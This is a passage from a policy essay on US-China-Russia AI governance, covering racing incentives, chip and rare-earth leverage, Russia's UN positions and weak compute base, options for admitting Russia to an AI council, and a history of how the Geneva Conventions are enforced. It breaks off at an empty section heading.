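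Limits on training are harder to agree on because they affect who is ahead. Cui Fan, a professor of trade in Beijing, told Global Times that Washington seems to want the two countries to manage risks together while it keeps its advantage. That seems to match what Trump and Bessent have said. That approach is a workable basis for warning each other about rogue agents, but not for a cap on compute. OpenAI's American-led body is not a workable basis for a cap either.

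### Fear and trust

In the version of the earlier racing example where a single racer is enough to cause the disaster, shared fear gives governments a reason to hold back, but mistrust gives them a reason to race. Suppose that only the United States and China are in the race. Racing is worth 10 to each, and both lose L if either of them races. A government that races gets 10 − L whatever its rival does. If it holds back, it gets 0 when its rival also holds back and −L when its rival races. If p is the probability it gives to its rival holding back, its expected result from holding back is −(1 − p)L, which is better than racing only if p is greater than 10/L.

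| Loss a government expects if anyone races | Confidence in its rival that it needs before holding back |
|---|---|
| 8 | No amount is enough |
| 12 | More than 83% |
| 20 | More than 50% |
| 50 | More than 20% |

A government that greatly fears the disaster can hold back without much trust in its rival. If it thinks the danger is small, it will race even against a rival it trusts completely. Each side's fear also affects the other's trust. When Trump mocks the idea that AI could kill everyone, Chinese leaders have less reason to expect American restraint, whatever he says to Xi in private.

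Fear of the rival's victory has the opposite effect. Suppose a government expects to lose 20 from the disaster and a further 20 if its rival alone wins the race. It would then lose 40 by holding back alone, and would need to be more than 75% confident, instead of 50%, that the rival would hold back too. To say "Whoever wins SI wins" is to claim that this further loss is very large.

On the public evidence, the two governments do not have the same fear about AI. Xi speaks regularly about human control. Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) reports that before the September summit, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave super intelligence "exactly where it is" and that China agreed. The two governments most plausibly share a concern about criminals and terrorists with powerful AI, and about accidents that either might mistake for an attack by the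 other. Those concerns are enough to justify an incident channel, but probably not enough to make either government slow its own developers.

### Chips and the new Congress

Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened its rules on advanced chips, including those in overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. China's foreign ministry called this economic coercion, and its commerce ministry threatened countermeasures the day before Trump arrived, according to a CNN analysis published in Japanese. Tensions had also risen over allegations, which Beijing denies, that Chinese intelligence had targeted the head of Nvidia.

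The controls keep China behind, which is why Amodei wants them to stay in place while the two sides negotiate. They also confirm Beijing's suspicion that American talk of safety is a form of containment. The controls may not remain useful as a bargaining tool. The most advanced Nvidia chip China can buy under licence is the H200, and Bessent says China has ordered few of them because it is trying to build its own chips, though he thinks it is many years behind. Trump has acknowledged that China will develop its own chips if it can't get American ones.

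China also has leverage through its near-monopoly on rare earths and other minerals that the technology industry needs. Its rare earth exports to the United States remain about 75% below their level before China restricted them, according to figures from the think tank CSIS cited by CNN. Since each country can hurt the other's AI industry, they could in principle agree to keep chips and minerals flowing as long as both follow certain safety rules. But both governments have so far used this leverage in trade disputes, and if they also used it to enforce safety rules, a dispute over tariffs could end an AI agreement.

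Democrats will take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027. They could restrain some of Trump's trade policies, which would please Beijing. But they also want tighter controls on technology exports, especially since the Nvidia affair, and have voiced concern that Chinese technology threatens national security. Trump's friendly tone after the midterms reassured Wu Xinbo of Fudan University in Shanghai, who is quoted in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) as saying that the president's basic approach to China had not changed. Congress may matter more for a lasting agreement. A formal treaty needs the support of two-thirds of the senators voting, which would mean many votes from both parties. Trump could make an agreement without the Senate, but a later president could easily abandon it.

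Congress could also help, perhaps unintentionally, by requiring American developers to test their models before release. The United States would then have a domestic rule that it could ask China to match. The administration would have little ground to object to the rule coming from Congress, since Kratsios has argued that the people's representatives should make the rules.

### Signs of a real change

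Trump and Xi had met three times in 2026 by late November and plan to meet again at the G20 in Miami in December. A joint text on AI, with the same content in English and Chinese, would be a better sign than more summits or warmer language, which would prove little. The obvious place for it is the action plan for their relationship that the two leaders agreed in Shenzhen to draw up. If the plan appears and its section on AI names the responsible offices and the incidents they must report, each government will be able to hold the other to what the channel requires.

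The channel's first serious use would reveal still more about a government's commitment. A government that reported an accident at one of its own companies before journalists found out would be accepting embarrassment for the sake of the arrangement, whereas warning about the other country's companies would require no sacrifice.

The clearest sign that the United States had changed its position would be that it was willing to let outsiders check an American developer, or to relax a chip restriction in exchange for checks in China. Mandatory testing at home would be a smaller step in the same direction. Washington could do any of this while still denouncing global governance, so its actions deserve more attention than its speeches at the UN.

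For China, the equivalent would be a regulator stopping a leading company from publishing the weights of a dangerous model, even though the company would lose users abroad. Admitting foreign evaluators to a Chinese laboratory would be even stronger evidence. Beijing could also give WAICO a role in testing models and let it examine Chinese ones first.

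## Russia

Russia has a permanent seat on the UN Security Council and more nuclear warheads than any other country, but no AI developer near the frontier. The founders of an AI council would have to decide whether Russia counts as a leading nation. Moscow has already said that small groups should not write rules for AI.

### Rules from the UN, control at home

Foreign Minister Sergei Lavrov told the General Assembly on 26 September 2026 that generally recognised rules for AI can come only from all countries working as equals. Life.ru's *Правила для ИИ и безопасность в сети* (2026) reports that he also rejected "closed mechanisms", though he was speaking about information security. His deputy, Alexander Alimov, had said the same about AI in July, at the UN's Global Dialogue in Geneva. According to Sputnik's *Individual Countries, Companies Must Not Monopolize AI* (2026), Alimov argued that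 only the UN could guarantee the equality of states and non-interference in their internal affairs.

Russian diplomats do not favour the UN Security Council as the forum for AI. When the Council discussed AI in September 2025, Russia's Dmitry Polyansky called the discussion premature, though he compared the AI race to the arms race and said it might threaten humanity's existence. TASS reported that he also complained of an "unnatural" tilt towards Western states, which might impose their own approach on everyone else. His colleague Alexander Repkin repeated the complaint a year later, according to RAPSI's *Запад принял узкокорыстный подход к ИИ в ущерб инклюзивности* (2026). The complaint has some basis, since six of the Council's fifteen members in 2026 belong to NATO, but Russia can use its veto to stop those six from imposing anything on it there.

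Russia does not want new rules on military AI. Vasily Nebenzya, its ambassador to the UN, told the Security Council in October 2026 that existing law, including international humanitarian law, fully applies to weapons that use AI. He saw no convincing grounds for further preventive limits or bans, according to Mosregtoday's *Небензя: Россия не видит оснований для дополнительных ограничений «военного» ИИ* (2026).

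The fullest statement of this position is a working paper that the Russian Federation (2026) submitted to the UN in June. Russia accepts that humans must control AI weapons but wants each state to choose how. Its list of acceptable methods includes making a system more reliable, limiting its targets and flying time, testing it in realistic conditions, and being able to switch it off. A drone that chose its own targets could probably satisfy much of this list if its makers had tested it well and restricted where it flew. Russia also objects to bringing "reliability, explainability and traceability" into the talks because it considers such terms subjective, although its own list includes reliability.

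The working paper covers only military AI, but its principles would rule out most of an AI council's functions. Under them, states would exchange information voluntarily and regulate their own companies, without any "arbitrary international oversight". Russia also calls groups with limited membership "destructive", because they settle the rules among themselves and then present those rules to everyone else.

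Russia objects less to small groups that include it. It defends its privileges on the UN Security Council, and Putin signed the Shenzhen declaration with Trump and Xi. A year before the working paper, Russia had complained about narrow formats that exclude most UN members, and specifically mentioned the exclusion of major developers of AI weapons, including Russia. An invitation might therefore change its view of an AI council quite quickly.

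### Seventy-nine votes

Russia has also written its own AI resolution. The General Assembly's Second Committee, which handles economic questions, approved it on 24 November 2026 by 79 votes to 57, with 42 abstentions. Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua co-sponsored it. China, India and Brazil voted for it, according to 72news' *Комитет ГА ООН одобрил российскую резолюцию об искусственном интеллекте* (2026). The full Assembly is due to consider the text in December and will very probably pass it, because every UN member also sits on the committee.

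The resolution has thirteen points and excludes military uses. It supports the UN's scientific panel and Global Dialogue, calls for technology transfer to developing countries, and warns against a handful of companies and states monopolising AI. Of the 178 delegations that took part, 99 voted against or abstained, although Dmitry Chumakov, the Russian diplomat who presented the resolution, said that most delegations did not believe its opponents' excuses. Vedomosti's *В Генассамблее ООН приняли резолюцию по ИИ, предложенную Россией* (2026) notes that a Chinese resolution on AI cooperation had the support of 140 states in 2024. That resolution made a similar appeal to developing countries.

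Some of the opposition was procedural. The Assembly had created the panel and the dialogue by consensus. During the talks, some states accused Russia of opening a parallel negotiation about both and quoting selectively from the dialogue's summary. They also thought the draft paid too much attention to open-source technology. RAPSI's *Комитет Генассамблеи ООН одобрил российский проект резолюции по ИИ* (2026) reports Chumakov's reply that Russia had removed the most contentious passages and never meant to split the consensus.

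Russia has been much more isolated on military AI. In 2024 a committee of the Assembly voted 165 to 2 to encourage states to address its risks, with only Russia and North Korea opposed, according to the United Nations' *Fourteen New Drafts, Including on Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Military Domain*. The United States supported that text but joined Russia in voting against a similar one in 2025, the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* reports. The American delegation feared a step towards centralised global control of AI. The two governments now agree on what they oppose, but this is of little use to anyone designing a council.

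### Half a year behind the Chinese

Russia's best-known models are GigaChat, from the state-controlled bank Sberbank, and YandexGPT, from the internet company Yandex. Both have a large market at home, partly because Western competitors have left. Yandex's browser, which includes its AI assistant Alice, has about 71 million monthly users, according to Huxiu's *消失的大国* (2026).

Herman Gref, who runs Sberbank, said in September 2026 that Russian models were about six months behind Chinese ones, which were about six months behind American ones. He blamed a lack of computing power and expected the gap to last, according to Kommersant's *Греф назвал причину отставания российских ИИ-моделей от китайских* (2026). His estimate would put Russia about a year behind the United States, but the Jamestown Foundation's *Kremlin Adapting Western Chips for Military AI* puts Russia's lag in AI development at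 three to five years.

Even if Gref's figure is accurate, it probably overstates Russia's own ability, because Russian developers rely so heavily on Chinese work. Tests by the newspaper Novaya Gazeta found that models from T-Bank and the telecoms company MTS were built on Alibaba's open-weight Qwen models, according to bne IntelliNews' *Russia adopts AI regulations, lags behind in the race*. GigaChat's developers acknowledge drawing on DeepSeek's V3. Russia's new AI law lets a "national" model contain foreign parts with an open licence, according to the Atlantic Council. If Chinese companies stopped publishing their weights, Russia could fall much further behind.

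That makes a rule against publishing dangerous model weights more important for containing Russia than anything Russia might sign. It also gives Moscow a practical reason to promote open-source AI at the UN, apart from its concern for developing countries.

### Chips, power and drones

Russian data centres have a capacity of about 1.8 gigawatts, compared with 50.4 in the United States and 30.9 in China, according to Notizie.it's *Droni ucraini colpiscono data center russi*. These figures cover all data centres, and the gap in AI computing is presumably wider because Russia has few advanced chips. Two Ukrainian drone attacks in October knocked out 11% of Russian capacity, and repairs could take up to six months. Gref puts the annual shortfall in new capacity at up to 300 megawatts, the amount that xAI's Colossus alone drew in March 2025.

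Chips are harder to replace. Russia's imports of AI chips in 2024 were 84% below their level before the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, according to a Wall Street Journal analysis described in To Vima's *Putin Wanted AI Supremacy*. The figure omits some shipments through third countries, and buyers can still find advanced chips through intermediaries, but not in large quantities. In December 2025 a Russian manufacturer advertised a server that holds up to 20 of Nvidia's H200 chips, which are banned from export to Russia. One full server would exceed the computing power that the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would allow outside monitored facilities.

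Training a large model would take far more than one server. An H100 or H200 chip performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second during training, so a run of 10²⁶ operations would need roughly 29,000 chips for 100 days. They would cost around $900 million at 2025 prices and draw perhaps 40 megawatts, including cooling. The Russian state could pay for that, but it would have to smuggle in the equivalent of nearly 1,500 full servers, and frontier runs are already larger than 10²⁶ operations.

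Russia cannot make such chips itself. According to Huxiu, its factories mass-produce chips of the 90- to 180-nanometre generations, and its most ambitious target is to reach 28 nanometres, a technology from 2011, by 2030. The leading AI chips are around 3 nanometres. Sberbank wants to buy Chinese chips instead, but Telepolis' *Rosja uśmiecha się do Chin. Wszystko z powodu sankcji Zachodu* points out that it would compete with ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent for Huawei's limited output.

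Russia is much stronger at using existing AI in war. CSIS's *How Russia Is Reshaping Command and Control for AI-Enabled Warfare* reports that Russia prefers tools that have already worked in combat, such as computer vision, and adapts foreign open-weight models where its own are weak. The war in Ukraine also gives Russia battlefield data that few other armies have. None of this requires a training run large enough to concern an AI council.

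Russia's hackers could matter more to the council than its AI developers. Malware used by APT28, a hacking unit of Russian military intelligence, used a Qwen model hosted by Hugging Face to generate its commands, according to KCSI's *If You Can't Beat Them, Steal*. Russian hackers were formidable long before they had AI to help them. The NotPetya attack of 2017 spread from Ukraine to companies around the world and did about $10 billion of damage, by a White House estimate. In 2020 Russia's foreign intelligence service got into several US government departments through a routine software update. That agency might also be able to steal the weights of a frontier model, in which case Russia would not need to find 29,000 chips.

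### Does it need a founding seat?

The council would not need Russia to set rules on frontier training. Russia isn't training frontier models, so the United States and China can both gain from restraint without it. South Korea and the Netherlands, as chip suppliers, have a better claim to an early seat.

No agreement on AI in nuclear command can achieve much without Russia. The Federation of American Scientists estimated in 2025 that Russia had about 5,460 nuclear warheads, including retired ones awaiting dismantlement. New START, the last treaty limiting the American and Russian arsenals, expired in February 2026. According to the United Nations, 118 states voted for a 2025 resolution on AI in nuclear command, and nine voted against it, including Russia, France and the United States.

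Russia could also have a stake in frontier AI without building any. Its status as a great power rests largely on its ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. That ability would be in doubt if a rival's AI became good enough to track Russian submarines and mobile missile launchers. A frightened government might then prepare its forces to launch faster or let machines make more of the decisions. This is a good reason to keep Moscow informed about what advanced AI can do, but a weaker reason to give it a vote on how American or Chinese companies test their models.

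### A member that others have had to suspend

The leading industrial democracies brought Russia into their annual summits in the 1990s, turning the G7 into the G8, mainly to encourage its turn towards the West. The G8 had no treaty or formal expulsion procedure, so its members could easily exclude one of their number. Russia annexed Crimea on 18 March 2014. Six days later the other seven suspended it and moved their next summit from Sochi to Brussels. In 2023 they wrote a code of conduct for AI developers without Russia. The suspension kept the group working but did not return Crimea to Ukraine, and Trump has since called it a mistake.

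Russia's early dealings with the Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering, are a more encouraging example. The task force put Russia on its blacklist in 2000. Russia passed a law against money laundering and set up an agency to enforce it, came off the list in 2002 and became a member in 2003. After the invasion of Ukraine in 2022, the other members barred Russia from leadership roles and then, in February 2023, suspended its membership. Russia must still follow the standards and pay its dues, and it kept its place in a regional body for Eurasia, so some contact continued. An AI council could also suspend a member's rights while still holding it to its obligations.

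No such remedy exists where every member must agree. In March 2022 Russia refused to extend the mission that had monitored the conflict in eastern Ukraine for the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe, and the mission closed. That August, after four weeks of talks, Russia was the only state to reject the final document of a conference on the nuclear non-proliferation treaty, because of passages about a Ukrainian nuclear power plant that its troops had occupied. Russia was not objecting to a rule in principle in either case. Unrelated disputes could also block the decisions of an AI council that worked by consensus.

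Russia sometimes lets consensus groups succeed. In September 2026 the UN's expert group on autonomous weapons adopted a report with a working definition of the weapons and an account of how humans should control them. Repkin praised it to the Security Council as proof that the forum worked. The report suited Russia because it gave Russian diplomats a reason to oppose discussing the subject elsewhere. By late November the UN had put off talks on regulating AI weapons until 2028, according to 72news.

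The Biological Weapons Convention is the most worrying precedent. The Soviet Union signed it in 1972 and was one of its three depositary states, with the United States and Britain. Within about two years it had set up Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation that became a large part of the biggest biological weapons programme in history. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The authorities blamed contaminated meat, and Boris Yeltsin admitted the truth only in 1992.

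The Biological Weapons Convention had no provision for inspections. A state that suspected cheating could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Membership had few drawbacks for Moscow and gave it good cover, particularly since the United States had already ended its own offensive programme in 1969. A secret AI training run would in some ways be easier to hide than Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, because it wouldn't cause illness that could reveal it. Other states could therefore rely on a Russian signature on an AI treaty only as far as they could check compliance.

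### Out in 1929, in by 1949

Moscow's dealings with the Geneva Conventions show what can bring it into a treaty it distrusts. States adopted two conventions in Geneva in 1929, one on wounded soldiers and one on prisoners of war. The Soviet Union joined the first in 1931 but never joined the second. A Soviet legal opinion of that year objected to the prisoner convention's privileges for officers, such as exemption from work, and to its provision for separating prisoners by race. The Soviet government preferred to issue its own regulations and was wary of foreign inspectors in its camps.

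The Soviet Union had not joined the 1929 Geneva Convention on prisoners of war, and Germany used this as a pretext for denying Soviet prisoners its protections. In July 1941, a few weeks after Germany invaded, Moscow offered through Sweden to follow the older Hague rules on prisoners if Germany did the same, but Germany did not take up the offer. Roughly 3.3 million of about 5.7 million Soviet prisoners died. It is hard to say how much difference membership would have made, because German leaders had planned a war of annihilation in any case. The Soviet Union had itself shot nearly 22,000 Polish officers and other prisoners in 1940.

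After the Second World War, the Soviet Union boycotted the meetings that prepared the new Geneva Conventions, then surprised the other governments by sending a delegation to Geneva in April 1949. Its delegates were among the strongest supporters of protection for civilians. Their country had just lived through a brutal occupation, and their position could also embarrass the United States and Britain, which did not want the conventions to restrict bombing. The Soviet government signed the conventions that December and ratified them in 1954, with reservations stating that it would not accept certain parts.

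Three of these reservations dealt with matters of control:

- A power holding prisoners could not appoint a neutral state or a humanitarian organisation to look after their interests unless their own government agreed.
- A state that handed its prisoners over to another state would remain responsible for them.
- Prisoners convicted of war crimes under the principles of the Nuremberg trials would lose the convention's protection and serve their sentences like ordinary convicts.

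The reservation on war crimes was useful to the Soviet Union, which was still holding thousands of Germans it had convicted. North Vietnam later made a similar reservation and cited it when denying captured American airmen prisoner-of-war status.

So Moscow joined when it could help write the text, joining improved its image, and no outside body could act in its camps without its consent. In 1989 it went further, ratifying the first two Additional Protocols and accepting the fact-finding commission, but Russia withdrew that acceptance in 2019. Russia would probably act the same way on AI. It might well sign a short set of prohibitions that it had helped to draft, then enter reservations against the articles on inspection. The treaty could forbid such reservations, but Russia might then refuse to join.

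### A founding seat

Giving Russia a seat from the start would make it harder for Moscow to attack the council as a Western club. It would also bring a major cyber power into talks about stolen model weights and rogue AI agents, and could give all the leading nuclear powers the same warnings about dangerous systems. The American government might support the idea, since Trump has called Russia's removal from the G8 a mistake.

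The drawback of including Russia would be greatest if every founder had a veto. The five-member council in the earlier example had a 33% chance of unanimity. A sixth member that agreed to only half of the proposals would cut that to 16%. The drop would be smaller if Russia usually refused the same proposals as China. But Russia has often vetoed UN Security Council resolutions that China did not, so it clearly has objections of its own.

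Offering Russia the benefits of membership would also be difficult. Western governments have spent years trying to keep chips and other advanced technology from Russia. European members would be unlikely to agree to supply them while the war in Ukraine continued, and would hesitate to send a Russian official reports of unpatched security holes.

Russia would probably accept a seat on the council and drop its objection to closed formats. It would then ask for a veto and try to put sanctions on the agenda, since its diplomats already say that "discriminatory export control mechanisms" should be avoided. It would be unlikely to admit inspectors to a data centre that also served its army, and Chinese and American officials might use its refusal as an excuse for their own.

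### A door left open

The founders could instead start without Russia and let it join later on the same published terms as every other applicant, including incident reports and inspections. Russia could not then complain of special demands, and the founders would not have to decide in advance whether it had become trustworthy.

This would keep a likely obstructor off the council during its first years, when it most needs to prove that it works. The Task Force's experience from 2000 to 2003 suggests that Russia will change its laws to join a body it wants to belong to. But Russia was seeking closer ties with the West then, and it has since adapted to exclusion.

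The drawback is that Russia would be outside while the founders settled the rules, and it would certainly use that time to campaign against the council. It would probably call the council illegitimate, promote rival texts at the UN and encourage China's new AI organisation as an alternative. Its 79 votes in November show that other countries could be receptive, including India and Brazil, which the council may want as members. The founders could weaken the campaign by giving developing countries some of what they voted for, such as access to testing and computing power.

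Russia's attitude might change if membership became the only legal way to buy advanced chips. At the Shenzhen summit in November, Putin offered to cooperate with other countries on AI as long as this respected national sovereignty and protected data, according to Life.ru. Later that month, he acknowledged that an electricity shortage was holding back AI in Russia, as Charter97's *Санкции оставили Россию без передовых чипов для развития ИИ* (2026) reports. But an offer of chips would be credible only after a settlement in Ukraine, because the states that control the chips imposed most of the sanctions over the war.

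### A council that works around Russia

The founders could instead leave Russia out and rely on chip controls, with China discouraging anything that gets past them. They would avoid a difficult negotiation, and Western governments would not have to relax their sanctions. This looks easy because Russia is currently weak.

China has leverage over Russia. Russian businesses are rapidly adopting Chinese models because they are cheap and can run on local servers, according to The Moscow Times' *Russian Businesses Turn to Chinese AI Models as Demand Surges* (2026), and Sberbank wants Chinese chips. Telepolis reports that Huawei aims to make 750,000 Ascend 950PR chips in 2026 and that each should perform between an H100 and an H200. If so, about 4% of the year's output would be enough for the 10²⁶ run described above. China could therefore decide whether Russia trains a large model by supplying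 or withholding a small share of Huawei's chips.

It is less clear that Beijing would refuse. Xi and Putin promised closer cooperation on AI in May 2026, and China has little reason to punish a partner on behalf of a council that restricts China's own access to chips. China also has less leverage over military AI. It supplies less than 9% of the AI-related components in Russian drones, according to CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*. The drones still depend on Western parts that get through despite sanctions. Beijing would find it easier to stop its companies from publishing dangerous model weights, which would limit Russia without singling it out.

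If Russia were permanently excluded, it would have no reason to respect the council's rules and would probably put more effort into smuggling chips, renting data centres abroad and stealing model weights. Kazakhstan could become a test case, because it signed the September call for control of frontier AI and, Reuters reported in November, was expanding AI cooperation with Russia. Chip controls would have to cover both where chips go and what customers in such countries do with their computing power. Those governments would want something in return for checking.

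The open door is the best of the three options, mainly because it lets Russia join later without giving it a veto at the start. But it doesn't deal with nuclear weapons, which cannot wait until Russia qualifies for membership. Britain, France and the United States pledged in 2022 to keep humans in control of decisions to use them, and China joined the United States in a similar statement in 2024. Russia is not known to have made a comparable formal commitment. The other four could ask Russia for a one-sentence pledge now, which would not require a council seat, inspectors or chips.

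## How the Geneva Conventions work and how well they are obeyed

Every UN member, including Russia, has accepted the Geneva Conventions. Universal membership took about 140 years to reach. The conventions are still hard to enforce, because nearly every way of checking on a state at war requires that state's cooperation.

### From twelve signatories to 196

On 22 August 1864, twelve European states signed a convention of ten articles on wounded soldiers. Armies had to care for the wounded of both sides and leave alone the hospitals and medical staff that displayed a red cross on a white ground. Generals gave up little by agreeing to this, because a badly wounded enemy is no longer a threat and every army expects to leave some of its own wounded behind. The convention was open to other governments, and Russia joined in 1867, the United States in 1882 and China in 1904.

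Under the 1906 convention, the rules stopped binding anyone in a war if even one of the countries fighting it was not a member. Since the 1929 conventions, members have remained bound towards each other whoever else is fighting. Under the 1949 conventions, they must also follow the rules towards a non-member that accepts and applies them.

Membership grew quickly after 1949 as colonies became independent, partly because a new state could declare that its former ruler's ratification still bound it. The ICRC counted 191 members at the end of 2003, and there are now 196. A member may leave on a year's notice, though none ever has. If a member gives notice during a war, it stays bound until peace is made and the prisoners have gone home.

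### A captured sergeant

Suppose two states go to war and one captures a sergeant from the other's army. The third convention protects her at once, even if her captors deny that there is a war. They may ask her anything, but she only has to give her name, rank, date of birth and serial number, and they may not threaten or hurt her to learn more. If they doubt that she is a soldier, they must treat her as a prisoner of war until a tribunal decides. They may not try her just for having fought.

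Captors must let a prisoner of war send a card to her family and another to the ICRC's tracing agency within a week of her reaching a camp. The agency passes prisoners' names between the warring sides, so her own government knows who is holding her, which makes it much harder for her captors to kill her secretly.

The ICRC's delegates can then visit. Article 126 of the *Geneva Convention relative to the Treatment of Prisoners of War* allows them to go wherever there are prisoners and talk to them without witnesses. According to HaMoked's summary of the article in *Geneva Convention (III) relative to the Treatment of Prisoners of War*, the captor may refuse only for imperative military necessity, and only as an exceptional and temporary measure.

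The ICRC is a private association under Swiss law, and all the members of its governing assembly are Swiss. It cannot force a government to admit its delegates to prison camps. Governments let them in largely because the delegates report their findings to the captor in confidence, and would be less willing to do so if they expected the findings to be published. Confidentiality also means that the public may learn of abuse very late. In 2003, ICRC delegates warned American commanders about the mistreatment of prisoners in Iraq, but most people heard of it only when photographs from Abu Ghraib prison appeared in the spring of 2004.

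The conventions prohibit reprisals (otherwise unlawful acts meant to make an enemy return to the law) against the people they protect. Captors may not punish a captured soldier, for example, because her own army has been shooting its prisoners. For prisoners of war, this ban dates from 1929. Germany, Britain and Canada all belonged to the 1929 convention, but they still shackled prisoners in reprisal in 1942. German troops found British orders to tie prisoners' hands during the raid on Dieppe, and Germany responded by shackling more than a thousand British and Canadian prisoners. Britain and Canada then shackled German prisoners. Switzerland and the ICRC mediated, and Britain and Canada stopped in December, but Germany took almost another year.

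A guard who tortures the sergeant commits a grave breach, as does one who kills her, experiments on her, forces her to serve in the enemy's army or denies her a fair trial. The country holding her, and any other country where the guard turns up, must then try or extradite the guard, but for decades states rarely did so. In one of the first convictions, a Danish court sentenced a Bosnian refugee in 1994 for abusing prisoners in a camp in Bosnia. The International Criminal Court, which opened in 2002, can also try war crimes, but the United States, China and Russia are not members.

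### What other states owe her

Common Article 1, which opens all four conventions, commits every member "to respect and to ensure respect" for them in all circumstances. The captor must respect the rules, but lawyers have long argued over what the other 194 states must do, a debate that Just Security's *Geneva Convention III Commentary* traces. Under the ICRC's broad reading, a country that sells weapons to the captor must use its influence to stop the torture and must not supply weapons that would help the captor break the law.

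The International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, accepted a narrower duty in 1986. It ruled that the United States must not encourage the Contra rebels in Nicaragua to violate humanitarian law, and that it had encouraged violations by giving them a manual that advised killing officials. The American government has since denied that the ICRC's broad reading is legally binding, but says it promotes respect for the rules as a matter of policy.

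The broad reading would give the conventions their best chance of enforcement, because many armies depend on foreign weapons and money. In practice, states mostly apply it to their enemies. Adama Dieng, a former UN adviser on preventing genocide, calls this hypocrisy. In *A Amman, épargnez-nous une déclaration de plus !*, he accuses governments of condemning their adversaries' violations, playing down those of their allies and ignoring the risks of the arms they supply.

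### If it is a civil war

The sergeant would have far less protection if rebels captured her, or if she were a rebel and the government captured her. Most of the conventions' several hundred articles would not apply. Common Article 3 would still require her captors to treat her humanely, but she would not be a prisoner of war, and if she were a rebel, the government could try her for rebellion. The ICRC could offer to visit her, but the government could refuse the offer.

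States accepted Common Article 3, which covers civil wars, in 1949 partly because it is short and gives rebels no legal status. Most wars are now civil wars, so much of the protection the conventions provide depends on this one article.

A domestic court can sometimes enforce the Conventions. In 2002 President George W. Bush decided that Common Article 3 did not cover captured members of al-Qaeda. The US Supreme Court disagreed in 2006, and a week later the Pentagon told its staff to comply with the article. No international body had achieved that in four years, but the ruling's effect depended on the government obeying its own courts.

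### Checks that need the enemy's consent

The drafters meant neutral states to share the work of monitoring with the ICRC. Each side was meant to appoint one, called a Protecting Power, to look after its people in enemy hands. Switzerland did this for dozens of countries during the Second World War. But the enemy has to accept the choice, and warring governments have seldom agreed on one since. The ICRC's *Strengthening compliance with international humanitarian law* (2015), a report written with the Swiss government, found that the last reported case was three decades old. That was the Falklands War of 1982, in which Switzerland acted for Britain and Brazil for Argentina.

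The conventions also provide for an enquiry into an alleged violation if one of the warring parties asks for it. The two sides have to agree on how to conduct it, or at least on an umpire who will decide this. Governments have very rarely tried to use this procedure since 1929, and no attempt led to an enquiry.

The International Humanitarian Fact-Finding Commission, a standing body of fifteen experts created by Article 90 of Protocol I, was supposed to do better. It began work in 1991. If two states have both accepted its authority in advance, either can demand an investigation of the other, and the accused cannot refuse. Otherwise the commission needs the consent of those involved. It keeps its findings private unless all the parties to the conflict ask it to publish them.

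In October 2015 an American aircraft destroyed a hospital run by Médecins Sans Frontières in Kunduz, Afghanistan, killing 42 people. The charity called for an investigation by the International Humanitarian Fact-Finding Commission, which offered its services, but neither the American nor the Afghan government consented. The US military investigated itself and disciplined sixteen people. The commission's first investigation came in 2017, after an explosion in eastern Ukraine killed a paramedic working with the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe. That organisation requested the investigation, so no state had yet used its right to demand one.

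Russia withdrew its acceptance of the commission's authority on 23 October 2019 (Swiss Federal Department of Foreign Affairs, *Notification to the Governments of the States parties to the Geneva Conventions*, 2019). The Russian Foreign Ministry argued in its *Press release on the withdrawal of the declaration to Protocol Additional* (2019) that the commission had never worked effectively and that most members of Protocol I did not recognise its authority. Both points were broadly true. The Russian law on the withdrawal added that Russia was paying for a body on which it had no representative, and that others might abuse the commission's powers (UNIAN, *Kremlin publishes law revoking Protocol Additional to 1949 Geneva Conventions*).

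Russia's fear of abuse explains the timing of its withdrawal better than its complaint that the commission was idle, because an idle commission harms no one. Ukraine had also accepted the commission, so until Russia withdrew in October 2019, Ukraine could have demanded an investigation of Russian conduct. It no longer had that option after the full-scale invasion of February 2022. Russia says it may still agree to cooperate case by case, but so can any state that never accepted the commission. Of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, only Britain still accepts the commission's authority.

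### The reform that failed and its successor

Switzerland and the ICRC had tried to repair this machinery through nine rounds of talks from July 2012 to April 2015, in which more than 140 states took part. An early paper listed eleven things a new system might do, including country visits, urgent appeals and the examination of complaints. States gave priority to regular reports, discussions of general themes and fact-finding. By the end, fact-finding had also dropped out of the core plan, and what remained was the annual meeting that states rejected in December 2015.

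The remaining proposal posed little threat to any state. According to the ICRC, states insisted throughout that the system be voluntary, avoid politicisation, and involve neither a new treaty nor changes to existing ones. The ICRC's *Meeting of States on strengthening compliance with international humanitarian law* noted that most of the states consulted wanted a regular meeting. But the process required consensus, and a minority blocked it. Peter Maurer, then the ICRC's president, complained that the proposal had addressed every concern raised in the talks.

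States agreed instead to keep talking for another four years. Those talks also ended without consensus, according to the ICRC's *Strengthening compliance with international humanitarian law*, which covers the period to 2019. The failure suggests that some governments objected to having any permanent forum where others could raise their conduct, rather than to a particular clause.

In 2024 the ICRC tried a different method and joined Brazil, China, France, Jordan, Kazakhstan and South Africa in launching a global initiative to make humanitarian law a political priority. Governments join individually, so none can veto the project. The initiative had 118 members in mid-August 2026 and 127 by early November, when the ICRC hosted a meeting in Geneva (Arab News' *Red Cross chief urges international law respect amid rampant abuses*). The United States, Russia and Israel have not joined.

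More than 160 countries helped develop the initiative's practical guidance, which covers topics such as how armed forces should refer to the enemy and to civilians, and how to monitor soldiers' use of social media. Such guidance is useful because soldiers who hear every day that the enemy is subhuman are more likely to mistreat prisoners. Mirjana Spoljaric, the ICRC's current president, told the Geneva meeting that stricter rules were unnecessary and that governments needed the political will to apply the existing ones.

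The members were due to meet in Jordan on 7 December and issue a declaration. A Western diplomat expected the conference to avoid mentioning specific violations, especially those of major powers, according to The National's *Jordan to host talks on upholding laws of war* (2026). This restraint has helped the initiative grow, but it also means that a government can join without changing its conduct in a war it is already fighting. Before the conference, Dieng pleaded against yet another declaration.

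### What the statistics show

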